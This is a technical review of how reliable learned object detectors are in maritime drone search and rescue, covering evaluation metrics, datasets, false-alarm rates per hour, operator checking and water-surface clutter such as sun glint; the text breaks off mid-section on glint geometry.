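# Reliability of learned object detectors in drone search and rescue at sea: false detections from water reflections and the effect of altitude

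## How a drone searches the sea and how a detector reads its images

Maritime search and rescue means finding people in distress at sea and bringing them to safety. Lookouts on ships, lifeboats and helicopters have long searched by eye. Drones, small aircraft with no crew on board, can now search too. They can fly lower than helicopters, respond faster and cost less, according to the survey *Maritime Search and Rescue Missions with Aerial Images* (Martinez-Esteso, Castellanos and colleagues, 2024).

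A drone's camera produces more video than a tired operator can watch closely, so many research systems pass the images to a detector. This is a neural network that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class, such as "person" or "boat", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Over water, detectors tend to mistake sunlight on the waves for people and to miss people who take up only a few pixels when the drone flies high.

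### The search task

A ship travelling at 18 knots leaves a person who falls overboard about 550 metres behind each minute, and it needs several minutes to slow down and turn back after the alarm. It also cannot turn sharply, because it might run the person over. *MOBDrone* (Cafarelli, Ciampi and colleagues, 2022) gives these reasons why such rescues are slow, and adds that currents and late alarms often leave the crew unsure where the fall happened.

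A drifting person's position becomes more uncertain with time. A current of one knot carries a person 1.85 kilometres in an hour. If nobody knows which way the current runs, the person could be anywhere in a circle of about 11 square kilometres after one hour and about 43 after two, because doubling the delay quadruples the area. Searchers know something about the wind and current, so their search area is smaller, but it follows the same trend.

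A person in the water becomes hypothermic when their core body temperature drops below 35°C. *On Automatic Person-in-Water Detection for Marine Search and Rescue Operations* (Taipalmaa, Raitoharju and colleagues, 2024) reports that this can take anywhere from minutes to hours, depending on the water temperature and clothing; it takes much longer in a drysuit than in ordinary clothes. People can survive past the onset of hypothermia, but some drown well before it. Survival also depends on the height of the fall, the sea state, and whether the person is conscious and can swim. Cafarelli and colleagues cite an estimate that 85 to 90% of man-overboard incidents end in death. They also report that falls overboard caused 84 of the 550 deaths in accidents in EU waters or involving EU ships between 2014 and 2020.

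A person in the water is hard to detect from above because little of the body shows. A swimmer appears mostly as a head and perhaps shoulders, and an unconscious person may float partly submerged. People who fall from large ships are unlikely to be wearing a life jacket, so they usually lack the bright orange that would make them easier to see in images.

### One frame, from camera to rescue boat

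The camera records video, typically at 30 frames a second. Fast flight blurs the image, and so does dim light, because it requires a longer exposure. In *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search*, Ning and Vandewalle (2026) blurred drone footage to imitate longer exposures and retrained their detectors for each one. On a benchmark scale of 0 to 100, the stronger of their two conventional detectors scored 15.6 on the original frames, 9.4 at an exposure of 100 milliseconds and 4.8 at 200. Exposures this long are for dusk or night, so blur would affect a daytime search less.

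A neural network takes an image of fixed size, usually much smaller than the camera's, so the frame is shrunk first. In one of Ning and Vandewalle's frames, 1,920 pixels wide, a person fills a box of about 23 by 26 pixels, roughly one part in 3,200 of the picture. Their system shrinks the frame to a third of its width and height, which leaves the person about 8 by 9 pixels. Taipalmaa and colleagues cut each side by a factor of four, to 256 by 480 pixels, because larger inputs were too slow for their equipment. They acknowledge that this makes people very hard to detect from high altitude.

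The alternative is tiling, which means cutting the large image into pieces and running the detector on each at full resolution. *MITE-Net* (Xu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 4K video (3,840 by 2,160 pixels) with a detector from the YOLO family, a popular line of fast networks. A person counted as found once the detector had matched them in at least three of five consecutive frames. The detector found 83% of the people with shrunken frames, taking 32 milliseconds per frame, and all of them with nine tiles, taking 209 milliseconds. Tiling also cut the false alarm rate from 16.8% to 3.1%, but it raised the average wait before the system locked on to a person from 11 frames to 63. The test used a single recording with about twelve people in view, so the difference in the share found is probably only two people.

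The network returns a list of candidate boxes, many with very low scores. Software discards every box whose score is below a chosen threshold; Ning and Vandewalle used 0.25. Several of the remaining boxes often surround the same person, so a step called non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes others of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the next-highest box left. This can leave two people who are clinging together with only one box. Some newer networks do not use this step.

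**Alert and human check.** A surviving box can trigger an alert at once, or only after it recurs over several frames. An operator then checks the image. Taipalmaa and colleagues argue for low thresholds because a missed person may die, whereas rescue personnel can check false detections fairly easily as long as there are not too many. If the operator agrees that the box holds a person, the drone's position, altitude and camera direction give an approximate location for the rescue boat.

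The detector can run on a ground station or on the drone itself. A ground station has ample computing power but depends on a radio link. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection in Maritime Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Imagery*, list the link's drawbacks as unstable communication, limited bandwidth and delay, all of which degrade the images before the detector gets them. On-board processing removes the need to transmit images before detection, but it must work within the drone's weight and battery limits. The drone still has to send the operator an alert and a small image crop, which take far less bandwidth than continuous video.

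Small computers can now handle the processing. Ning and Vandewalle ran a detector on a Jetson Orin Nano, a compact Nvidia board, in about 136 milliseconds per sample, or seven samples a second. Xu and colleagues reached 30 frames a second on 4K video with an older Jetson board. Their system looks for small moving spots in a reduced image, then cuts only those spots out of the full-resolution frame and passes them to a tiny network. It found every person in the test recording, and detection drew 3.2 watts, compared with 13.5 for tiling. However, its false alarm rate was 68%. Passing on 10 candidate spots per frame instead of 25 halved that rate, and the system still found every person in that recording.

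### The basic measures, on a small example

In an invented example, a few frames contain four people in total, A to D, and a detector returns five boxes with scores above 0.25.

| Box | Score | What is there | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | Person A | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.81 | Person B | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.64 | Sunlight on a wave | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
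| 4 | 0.47 | Person C | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.31 | Foam | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Boxes 1, 2 and 4 are true detections. Boxes 3 and 5 are false detections (false positives). Person D has no box and is a miss (a false negative). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real people that the detector reports. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector has precision 0.60 and recall 0.75. Raising the threshold to 0.5 removes the false detection of foam but also the true detection of Person C, so precision rises to 0.67 and recall falls to 0.50.

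A reported box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is high enough, usually at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Person C's true box is 8 by 8 pixels. If the detector reports a box of the same size two pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 6 × 8 = 48 pixels and together cover 64 + 64 − 48 = 80, so the IoU is 0.6 and the box passes. An error of three pixels lowers the IoU to 40/88, or 0.45. The box then counts as a false detection and Person C as a miss, although an operator would see practically the same alert. For a boat 80 pixels across, the same three-pixel error leaves an IoU of 0.93.

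Average precision (AP) summarises the whole list in one number, without fixing a threshold. It takes each step up in recall, multiplies it by the best precision available at that recall or higher, and adds the results. Here the first three people each add 0.25 of recall, at precisions of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.75. Nothing reaches Person D, so the last quarter adds zero:

AP = 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0 ≈ 0.69

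If Person C's box were that one pixel further off, AP would drop to 0.50.

Benchmarks report AP in two main forms. AP50 requires an IoU of 0.5. AP50:95 is stricter, averaging AP over ten IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.75, an 8-pixel box can be off by only one pixel. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over object classes, but many papers also use "mAP" for the strict form, so two mAP figures may measure different things. Cafarelli and colleagues prefer AP50 for rescue because finding the person matters more than outlining them exactly. Taipalmaa and colleagues would relax the IoU requirement further and focus on the thresholds that give the fewest misses.

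These measures all count boxes in frames. They do not give the chance that one pass of the drone finds a given person, which search planners express through a quantity called sweep width.

### Three public data sets

Most published results rest on a few collections of drone images in which people have marked the true boxes by hand.

| | SeaDronesSee | MOBDrone | Finnish person-in-water set |
|---|---|---|---|
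| Size | Over 54,000 frames, of which 5,630 images for detection | 126,170 frames | Over 72,000 frames |
| Altitude | 5 to 260 m | 10 to 60 m | Up to 120 m |
| Camera pitch | Level to straight down | Straight down, a few shots at 45° | Always straight down |
| In the water | Over 20 volunteers, with and without life jackets | Two divers, acting conscious or unconscious | One swimmer per frame |
| Frames with nothing to find | Not a design feature | About 28% | None |

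SeaDronesSee has the widest range. To build it, Varga, Kiefer and colleagues (2021) flew several drones with five cameras over volunteers in open water and logged the altitude, camera angle, speed and time for every image. (The angle runs from 0 to 90 degrees, with 90 straight down, which corresponds to a camera pitch of 0 to −90.) Few drone data sets include such a record, which lets researchers sort errors by flying conditions. Coverage is uneven, though. About half of the detection images come from below 50 metres, and at greater heights the camera mostly pointed straight down. Boats are over-represented because safety rules required them near the swimmers.

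Individual images were assigned at random to training, validation and test sets, and each video was cut into three segments, one for each set. Using segments avoids scattering neighbouring frames across the sets, but a test image can still show the same swimmers in the same water and light as a training image. A good test score is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would work on a different sea on a different day.

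The MOBDrone footage comes from a closed beach near Pisa, where two professional divers acted as people overboard. Its 34,976 frames without annotated objects are valuable because a searching drone mostly films empty water. Cafarelli and colleagues tested nine detectors on MOBDrone that were trained only on everyday photographs, and the best reached an AP50 of 0.38. Training on the footage does not necessarily help much. Ning and Vandewalle trained on some of the recordings and tested on others, and their best conventional detector reached an AP50 of 0.35. At a threshold of 0.25, it found 38% of the people in the sampled frames. Their networks were trained from scratch and used downscaled images, so a team with more resources could probably do better.

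The Finnish set, from Taipalmaa and colleagues, covers sea and lake sites around Turku in the summer and early autumn of 2020. They put each video clip wholly into training or wholly into testing, and kept one site, Littoinen, out of training to test detectors on unfamiliar water. The set's weakness is that every frame contains a swimmer, so it cannot be used to measure how often a detector would raise an alarm over water with nobody in it, although a detector can still make false detections in these frames, such as on a rock or a bird. Taipalmaa and colleagues also did not record the distance to the swimmer, so they use the size of the box around the swimmer as a rough substitute.

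### Contests and the best scores so far

The Maritime Computer Vision workshop (MaCVi) has run the field's main public contests, but it has moved away from object detection in drone images. *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023* (2022) describes two drone contests, one for detecting objects and one for tracking them, both on SeaDronesSee. Of these, the second edition kept only tracking, which means following each object through a video and recognising it again when it comes back into view. Kiefer, Žust and colleagues report 49 entries from ten teams in *2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2024*. The winner had a recall of 0.87 and a precision of 0.90, but the organisers merged boats and people into one class, so neither number measures how well it found people.

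No later edition has had a contest for finding people from drones:

- For 2025, Kiefer, Žust and colleagues (2025), in *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025*, describe tasks for uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles.
- The five contests of 2026 covered matching buoys to charts, detecting vessels in thermal images and three kinds of image segmentation, according to Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues (2026), in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*. Swimmers appear in one of them, but as seen from a boat.
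- The 2027 edition has contests on divers in sonar data, underwater photographs and estimating a boat's motion from video, as Kiefer, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026), in *5th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*, set out.

It is hard to name the best detector because there is no current contest. In 2022, the top mAP on the original SeaDronesSee detection track was 36%. The winner of the 2023 contest scored 62%, with an AP50 of 91%. That contest used a second version of the data set, so the difference between the scores does not show how much detectors improved.

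Two recent figures can't be ranked against the contest winner's because they come from separate groups with their own test arrangements. Satore, Jao and colleagues reported in December 2025 an AP50 of 88.8%, averaged over classes, for a small YOLO model on the second version of the dataset, using tiling and artificially altered weather and light. The highest strict mAP from 2026 in the sources used here is 49.6%, for the model YOLOv26m. It appears in a table of ten detectors that accompanies *RF-DETR Nano Finetuned on SeaDronesSee*, a documentation page from the benchmarking project DetectionBench. The project scored its models on the validation images because the labels for the official test images are secret.

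For a rescue, the scores for each class matter more than the overall score. DetectionBench reports that the smallest model in its RF-DETR series has an AP50 of 93% for boats and 65% for swimmers, and that under the strict measure the figures are 65% and 23%. The gap under the strict measure is partly due to box size, since a one-pixel error affects a swimmer's small box much more than a boat's. Box size is less likely to explain the AP50 gap, because AP50 is more forgiving of such errors. An mAP that averages swimmers with boats, jet skis and buoys therefore overstates how well this detector finds a person in the water.

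## Misses and false detections: how they are counted and what each costs

A rescue service needs to know whether one pass of the drone will find the person, and how often somebody will have to stop and check a false detection, such as a wave. Benchmark scores measure neither. Without the rate of false detections per hour of flying, a service can't judge the common argument among researchers that false detections do little harm.

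### Frames, encounters and hours

Benchmarks score each video frame separately. At 30 frames per second, a person who stays in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames, so the benchmark counts 300 people, and a detector that reports them in 150 of those frames has a recall of 0.5. Misses can also be counted per encounter, which is one pass of the drone over one person. However many frames it yields, an encounter ends with the person either found or missed. False detections involve no person, so they can't be counted per encounter, and it is more useful to count them per hour of flight or per square kilometre covered.

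Detectors with the same recall per frame can differ widely in how many people they find. Suppose a detector examines two frames a second, a person is in view for ten seconds, and recall per frame is 22%. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of at least one report in those 20 frames would be 1 − 0.78²⁰, or about 99%. But a dark wetsuit, a half-submerged body or poor light affects every frame of the pass. If these conditions alone determined detection, the detector would report 22% of people in every frame and the rest in none, so the chance of at least one report would be 22%. Real searches fall somewhere in between. The blur test by Ning and Vandewalle provides some evidence that misses cluster, since all three systems scored close to zero on one of the five test recordings.

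Taipalmaa and colleagues counted misses over windows of video instead of single frames, which comes closer to counting encounters. Their windows were up to 300 frames, or five seconds, long, and a swimmer counted as found if the detector reported them in at least half of a window's frames. With tiling, misses fell as the windows grew longer and eventually reached zero, although the same detector missed swimmers in single frames. One encounter can still be counted many times, since a swimmer filmed for a minute supplies twelve five-second windows, all in the same water and much the same light.

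The number of false detections also depends on the unit being counted. *Event Detection in Videos* (2026) gives the example of counting people who enter a scene. Someone who leaves and comes back counts once if the event is "a new person enters" and twice if it is "a person enters". A drone flying parallel tracks might pass the same floating log on three legs. If the detector mistakes it for a person each time, this could be counted as one object, three alerts or several hundred boxes, so a false alarm figure means little without the rule for merging detections.

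The number of false detections per hour is the number per frame multiplied by the frames examined per hour. Precision is the fraction of detected boxes that are correct, so it depends on how many people are in the images and cannot by itself give the hourly rate. For example, a detector with a recall of 0.8 that produces one false box in every five frames has a precision of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 0.80, on a benchmark with one swimmer in every frame. If the same detector examines two frames a second during an hour's flight over the sea, and one person is in view for ten seconds, it produces 16 correct boxes and 1,440 false ones, and its precision is about 0.01.

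The other measure is the number of false boxes per square kilometre searched. A drone flying at 10 metres a second and watching a strip 100 metres wide covers 3.6 square kilometres an hour, so 1,440 false boxes an hour is 400 per square kilometre. Flying faster over the same strip reduces the number per square kilometre caused by waves, because the camera spends less time on each patch of water, but it has little effect on the number of buoys and logs that trigger an alert.

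Another limitation of average precision (AP) is that it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves AP unchanged, but far fewer boxes may then exceed a fixed threshold. The clearest demonstration comes from forests. In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that look for whatever objects an operator names in words. Without extra training, all four had similar AP for people, between 54 and 58 on the strict measure. On 4,400 forest images with nobody in them, at a threshold of 0.25, GLIP produced about 21 false detections of people per image and at least one in every image. Two others produced false detections in 43% and 27% of the images, and OWLv2 produced none.

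Some of that spread comes from differences in how the networks scale their confidence scores rather than in how well they detect, since a threshold of 0.25 is strict for one network and lax for another. Retraining on forest images did not remove the differences. After retraining, GLIP had the highest AP for people, 68, but produced 3,172 false detections, compared with 301 for another network with an AP of 64.

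The same problem occurs in video surveillance. *From Frames to Events* (2026) reports that every leading model for spotting abnormal behaviour scored above 61% on a frame-by-frame measure where guessing gives 50%. Their precision on whole events was below 10%, even under a lenient rule for matching the reported time. A score of 61% is already modest, so the contrast is less stark than it looks, but the frame score did not show how many alarms would be false.

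### How the threshold trades misses against false detections

An operator can't change a trained detector in the middle of a search but can change its confidence threshold. Taipalmaa and colleagues measured the effect of doing so with a small YOLO network on their Finnish footage, using thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The network had more than three times as many misses at 0.9 as at 0.1. At 0.1, precision was still 0.888, so about eight of every nine boxes were correct. They conclude that low thresholds are reasonable at sea, because the extra boxes include swimmers and the number of false boxes does not rise dramatically.

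The precision of 0.888 needs the conversion above before it can be applied to a search. Every frame in that data set contains a swimmer, and the test clips came from the same lakes and bays as the training clips. A precision of 0.888 means 0.126 false boxes for each correct one, which is at most 0.126 false boxes per frame with one swimmer per frame. If a drone examined two frames a second and the rate held over empty water, the detector would produce up to about 900 false boxes an hour. The true figure would be lower if the detector missed many swimmers, because at the same precision, fewer correct boxes mean fewer false ones.

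Taipalmaa and colleagues also varied the intersection over union (IoU) that a box needs to count as correct, from 0.10 to 0.75. Unlike the confidence threshold, the IoU threshold doesn't change which boxes are kept, only which ones count as correct, so lowering it reduces the number of misses counted without improving the detections. They argue for a low IoU threshold because people in the water drift anyway, the boxes around them are tiny, and a box that barely overlaps the swimmer still brings the boat to the right place. They show three frames in which the overlap was between 0.1 and 0.25 and the box would clearly have led rescuers to the person.

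In a lake experiment, Li, Taipalmaa and colleagues (*Towards Active Vision with UAVs in Marine Search and Rescue*) noticed that their detector sometimes drew its box around the churned water beside a swimmer. The usual rule, which requires an IoU (the overlap between the predicted and true boxes) of at least 0.5, counts such a box as both a false detection and a miss. The team therefore also tried counting any box within 100 pixels of a person as correct. With their camera, 100 pixels covers about 4.5 metres of water from a height of 120 metres. Under this rule the detector missed fewer than 10% of people at every altitude, whereas the IoU rule left more than half undetected. The average score for the whole set hardly changed between IoU thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, so "more than half" probably applies only to the highest flights. The 100-pixel rule also accepts a box on an unrelated wave near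 a swimmer.

Taipalmaa and colleagues object to AP because of the threshold results. AP summarises performance across all confidence thresholds, but a rescue team will use a single, low one. The detector with the higher AP may do better than another at high thresholds but worse at 0.1, where the choice of network is most likely to determine whether a swimmer is missed. They recommend counting misses at the threshold the team intends to use, while checking that false detections stay manageable.

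This advice works for tuning one detector but less well for choosing between two, because 0.1 on one network's scale may correspond to 0.4 on another's, as the forest results suggest. A fairer comparison sets both detectors to the same number of false detections and counts how many people each finds. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, did this for a search drone. At a similar false-alarm rate, a standard small YOLO network found 54.5% of people and a miniature network designed for weak on-board computers found 10.4%. This measure would be easier for a rescue service to use if it counted false alarms per hour instead of per frame.

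### From precision to false detections per hour

Readers can often calculate the number of false detections from published precision and recall figures. Ning and Vandewalle's blur test is a good example because the footage is maritime and 392 of the 843 samples contain nobody. The samples were taken every half second and contain 835 people in total. Ning and Vandewalle compared two conventional detectors, YOLOv8n and RT-DETR-R18, with RVT-T, a network that reads data from an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole images. The conventional detectors worked on frames blurred to imitate a 100-millisecond exposure.

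Recall multiplied by 835 gives the number of people found. Dividing that number by precision gives the total number of "person" boxes, and subtracting the people found from this total gives the number of false boxes.

| | YOLOv8n | RVT-T | RT-DETR-R18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 22.16% | 37.25% | 30.42% |
| People found | 185 | 311 | 254 |
| Precision | 51.10% | 48.67% | 31.47% |
| All "person" boxes | 362 | 639 | 807 |
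| False boxes | 177 | 328 | 553 |
| False boxes per sample | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| False boxes per hour, at two samples a second | about 1,500 | about 2,800 | about 4,700 |

In only seven minutes of test video, YOLOv8n produced 177 false boxes, or one every 2.4 seconds, and missed 650 of the 835 people. This was the fewest false boxes of the three systems. RT-DETR-R18 has the better AP of the two conventional detectors, 9.4 against 6.9, but it produced three times as many false boxes, so choosing between them by AP would mean more interruptions for the operator. The comparison is not quite fair, because all three systems used a threshold of 0.25 even though their confidence scales differ. A higher threshold for RT-DETR-R18 would have removed some false boxes along with some correct detections of people.

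The hourly figures apply one test's conditions to a whole flight, and the open sea could produce more or fewer false boxes. It might produce fewer because the test footage comes from a beach and includes boats, surfboards, driftwood and lifebuoys, which are rarer offshore. Some of the 177 false boxes probably touch a real person and would have helped a rescuer, because about half the people in the test were so small that an error of a few pixels fails the IoU rule. Many boxes are also repeats of one object in successive samples, which software could merge into a single alert.

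A real search at sea might equally produce more false detections. Waves and breaking foam are larger offshore, and the sun may be at a worse angle. MOBDrone was filmed at no more than 60 metres, while a search may fly higher, with more water in each frame. As a rough check, Venkat and Anjali report 0.64 to 0.86 false detections per frame, pooled over their tests, which were not at sea. That is at or above RT-DETR-R18's rate, so Ning and Vandewalle's numbers are not abnormally high for research systems of this kind. A commercial product should do better, but how much better is unclear unless its makers publish a rate of false detections per hour.

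### The argument that false detections are cheap

Li and colleagues argue that false positives need not have much effect on a search, but a false negative means that the drone has missed a person. Taipalmaa and colleagues argue for low thresholds on the same grounds. The reasoning is that a human can check every box, each check is quick, and a miss can kill, so a detector should report anything that might be a person.

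Decision theory gives a simple rule for when to raise an alert. Let p be the probability that a box holds a person, C the loss from checking a false box and M the loss from missing a person. An alert is worthwhile when p × M > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C/(C + M). If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a wasted check, the operator should look at every box with more than about a one in a thousand chance of being a person. This means accepting a very low threshold and hundreds of false alarms for every find. The rule assumes that p is a true probability, which detector scores often are not, but the case for a low threshold holds even if p is off by a good deal.

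C depends on how many boxes there are, although the rule treats it as constant. A false box takes a few seconds of an operator's time when they are free, but when they are busy it keeps them from checking another box, which may have been the swimmer. When boxes arrive faster than the operator can check them, lowering the threshold further reduces the share that gets checked, and the operator may never see the extra detections.

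The claim that a miss can kill also confuses missed frames with missed encounters. It is true when the detector never reports a person during a pass, but a missed frame is usually harmless if the detector reports the person in the next one. The threefold rise in misses in the Finnish experiment is a rise in missed frames. A higher threshold would cause deaths only to the extent that it removes every report of a person during a pass. Taipalmaa and colleagues' own results with five-second windows suggest that this happens much less often than the frame counts imply, at least in familiar water.

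### Whether checks are quick enough

At five seconds per check, YOLOv8n's 1,500 false boxes an hour would take 125 minutes to check for every hour of flight. An operator who could spend half their time checking would get through 360 boxes an hour, which corresponds to one false box in every 20 samples. YOLOv8n produced about four times as many. Five seconds is an assumption, and an optimistic one if the drone has to turn back or descend for a better look, which also takes up search time.

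The best evidence from a real search is from land. Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, describe the search for a hiker who went missing in Japan in April 2023. Drone teams collected 98.9 gigabytes of photographs and video over about three weeks. Manzini and Murphy trained a detector on a public data set of people in wild terrain. Its AP there was 80.1 under the standard scoring rule and 91.5 under a rule designed for search and rescue, the latter statistically tied with the best published result. They then ran the detector on 18,759 images from the search, mostly video frames sampled twice a second.

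The detector marked boxes in 1,377 images from the search for a hiker, who was still missing when the paper came out. People checked all of these images and passed four on to the search teams. The boxes in most of the others contained bushes, rocks and branches. The detector also repeatedly failed to mark members of the search party who were plainly visible.

The images correspond to about 2.6 hours of video, so the detector flagged roughly 530 images per hour of footage. That is a third of the rate calculated for YOLOv8n, and a small team could handle it after the flights. Manzini and Murphy had judged it impractical to inspect all 18,759 images by hand, so the detector was useful because it reduced the number to review by 93%, even though 99.7% of the images it flagged yielded nothing useful. An older method that looks for unusual colours left them 5,234 images to review, none worth passing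 on. Nobody knows whether the hiker appeared in any of the 17,382 images that the detector left unmarked.

For a person in the water, review after the flight may come too late, so detections have to be checked while the drone is flying, often by someone with other work to do. The simulated surveillance task in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) also divided the operator's attention. Each participant supervised four drones and could see either the control screen or the threat-detection screen, but not both at once, so every check took them away from flying.

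### Whether people check well

A human check corrects only errors that the human can see. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) make this point in *AegisBench*, where they tested three detectors on search images taken over land and altered to imitate bad conditions. When they cut the light by about 4.5 camera stops, to roughly a twentieth, recall fell to exactly zero for all three detectors on both data sets. On 300 real night photographs of city streets, one of the detectors found 2 of 759 people. The detectors mostly failed by missing people entirely, and the boxes they did keep were usually still on the person. An operator looking at a frame without boxes cannot tell whether it contains nobody or the detector missed the people in it.

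A human operator can reject false detections but can catch misses only by also searching the video. Whether they do so depends partly on trust and attention. People watching for rare events notice fewer of them over time, and this decline often begins within the first half hour, which is a good reason to use a detector. But a detector that usually seems right gives operators a reason to watch even less.

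In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), participants searched images for people carrying weapons, with and without a detector's suggestions. With the suggestions, they judged what they looked at more accurately, wrongly accusing fewer unarmed people. The suggestions did not significantly reduce the number of targets they missed because they never looked at them. If rescue operators behave the same way, they will be no more likely to notice a person the detector misses than if they had searched without it.

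*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) summarises earlier experiments, several of which found that false alarms damaged people's performance and their trust in an aid more than misses did. The usual explanation is that an operator who has dismissed a run of false alerts responds more slowly, or not at all, to a real one, so a person the detector correctly found could still be missed.

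The same paper cautions that most of those experiments used difficult detection tasks, and that one comparing easy false alarms with easy misses found similar effects on trust. A detector's mistakes can also make people perform worse without making them trust it any less. A swimmer's head among waves is a difficult target, so sea search is closer to the experiments in which false alarms did more harm. But the simulated drones in the 2020 surveillance task were right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, whereas on the hourly figures above, well under 1% of a detector's alerts over open water would be right. None of the experiments named here tested an aid with so few correct alerts.

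Drone trials that asked operators how they felt are more encouraging. Participants in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) reported less mental demand, effort and frustration when an AI assistant helped them assess casualties from drone video, and they found it understandable and dependable. These ratings are subjective, though, and triage begins after the casualties have been found. Operators would report low effort and high trust if the assistant worked well, but also if they had stopped checking its output.

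Detectors should also be compared with people watching the video unaided, who make false detections too. *Drone Efficacy Study* (Eyerman, Crispino and colleagues, 2018) reports 50 randomised trials in the hills of Ireland and Wales, in which teams without detectors searched for a rescue suit laid out as a casualty. Drone teams found the suit in 77% of their trials and ground teams in 85%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In paired trials where both teams found the suit, the drone teams were about three minutes faster on average, though the times varied too widely to generalise. In the debriefings, participants said that the drone teams had "a lot of false positives". The drone manufacturer DJI helped to run the study, which makes the results unfavourable to drones more credible.

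### How few is few enough

Taipalmaa and colleagues, who defend low thresholds, say that checking detections is easy provided the number of false ones is "not overwhelmingly large", and in their own test it was not. That condition is hard to guarantee in advance, because the number depends on where and when the drone flies. Venkat and Anjali set thresholds to meet a false-alarm target at one location, but at new locations the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as the target allowed. A service that planned for 360 alerts an hour could get 1,200. Glare can cause a larger increase. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani added strong artificial glare to 862 test images, one detector's false detections rose from 33 to 655, while its recall fell from 0.88 to 0.63. The operator would have had about a third more alerts to check, and nearly half of them would have been false, compared with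 about 3% without the glare.

Some systems therefore avoid sending an alert for every detection. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) never treats a detection in a single frame as an event, on the grounds that continuous video would otherwise produce enough false alarms to make an accurate detector unusable. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes two score thresholds for a single operator supervising several search drones. Above the higher threshold, the drone stops and waits for the operator's decision. Between the two, it scans around the object on its own and sends an alert that expires if the operator is busy. If the scan does not raise the score past the higher threshold, the drone drops the detection.

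This keeps the threshold low, as argued, and uses the drone's time before the operator's. It also returns the decision about doubtful objects to the detector, because if a low-scoring alert for a real swimmer expires, the swimmer is missed without anyone reviewing the alert. With several drones, all the alerts go to the same screen, and four drones producing 360 alerts an hour each would give the operator one every two and a half seconds.

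## False detections caused by light on water

Light on the water is one reason the number of false detections varies so much between flights. A camera pointing straight down might record plain dark water in the early morning and hundreds of bright glints in the same place at midday. Researchers can use optics to predict fairly well which part of an image will contain glints, but they know much less about how many extra false detections and misses the glints cause, because few have measured them from the air.

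### Six kinds of clutter

Clutter is anything in the scene that a detector might mistake for a target. Over water, clutter comes mainly from reflections and white, churned water.

| Clutter | Cause | What the camera records | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun glint | Tilted wave surfaces mirror the sun | Small, very bright spots, often crowded together | Reports a person or boat in empty water, or misses a real one |
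| Mirrored sky | The surface mirrors sky or cloud | A blue or grey sheen with soft edges | Misses a target that no longer stands out |
| Mirror image | Calm water mirrors a boat or pier | An upside-down copy touching the object | Reports a second boat, or draws one box around both |
| Whitecap | Wind breaks the top of a wave | A white patch of foam | Reports a boat |
| Wake | A moving boat churns the water | A white streak behind the hull | Draws the box too long, or reports a second boat |
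| Splash | A swimmer's arms and legs churn the water | A white patch beside the head | Draws the box on the water next to the swimmer |

Edgington, Cline and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Marine UAV Drone Image Analysis with Sliced Detection and Clustering*, surveyed Monterey Bay, California, by drone at about 60 metres. The two most common reflections were sparkly glint and a sheen of mirrored sky. The researchers warn that reflections can cause enough false detections to overwhelm the later stages of processing, but give no counts.

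The best counts of false detections from glint come from cameras on small uncrewed boats. *Fast image-based obstacle detection from unmanned surface vehicles* (2015) compared several methods that divide a picture into water and obstacles. One method averaged 0.007 false positives when the scorers ignored glitter and 0.932 when they counted it, so glitter caused nearly all of its false positives. *Stereo obstacle detection for unmanned surface vehicles by IMU-assisted semantic segmentation* (2018) describes two forms of glint. A low sun produces one large bright region, which led the software to mislabel wide stretches of water, while small sparkles caused small false detections. A drone camera pointed steeply down will mostly record the sparkles.

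Whitecaps, rather than glint, can be the main cause of false detections. *FalconEye* (2025) describes a boat detector tested on SearchWing, a set of 14,947 drone images taken from up to 750 metres in light to moderate winds with many whitecaps. Of 140 false detections sorted by cause, large whitecaps account for 65 and small ones for 16, or 58% together. The rest come from the horizon, clouds, aircraft, structures at sea and boat-like silhouettes. Glint is not a separate category. A detector looking for people might make different errors, because large whitecaps, unlike sparkles, are much bigger than swimmers.

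White water can also help detection. Of the 85 boats that the *FalconEye* detector missed, 11 were recognisable only by their wake, so a detector trained to ignore all white streaks would lose a useful clue. Splashes can help too, since a box on the churned water beside a swimmer still guides a rescue boat to the right place.

### Where glint falls in the picture

A rough sea reflects sunlight like many small mirrors, called facets, tilted at different angles. A facet sends sunlight into the camera only if its normal, the line perpendicular to its surface, points exactly halfway between the directions of the sun and the camera. Cox and Munk (1954) worked out this geometry for cameras on aircraft in *Measurement of the Roughness of the Sea Surface from Photographs*.

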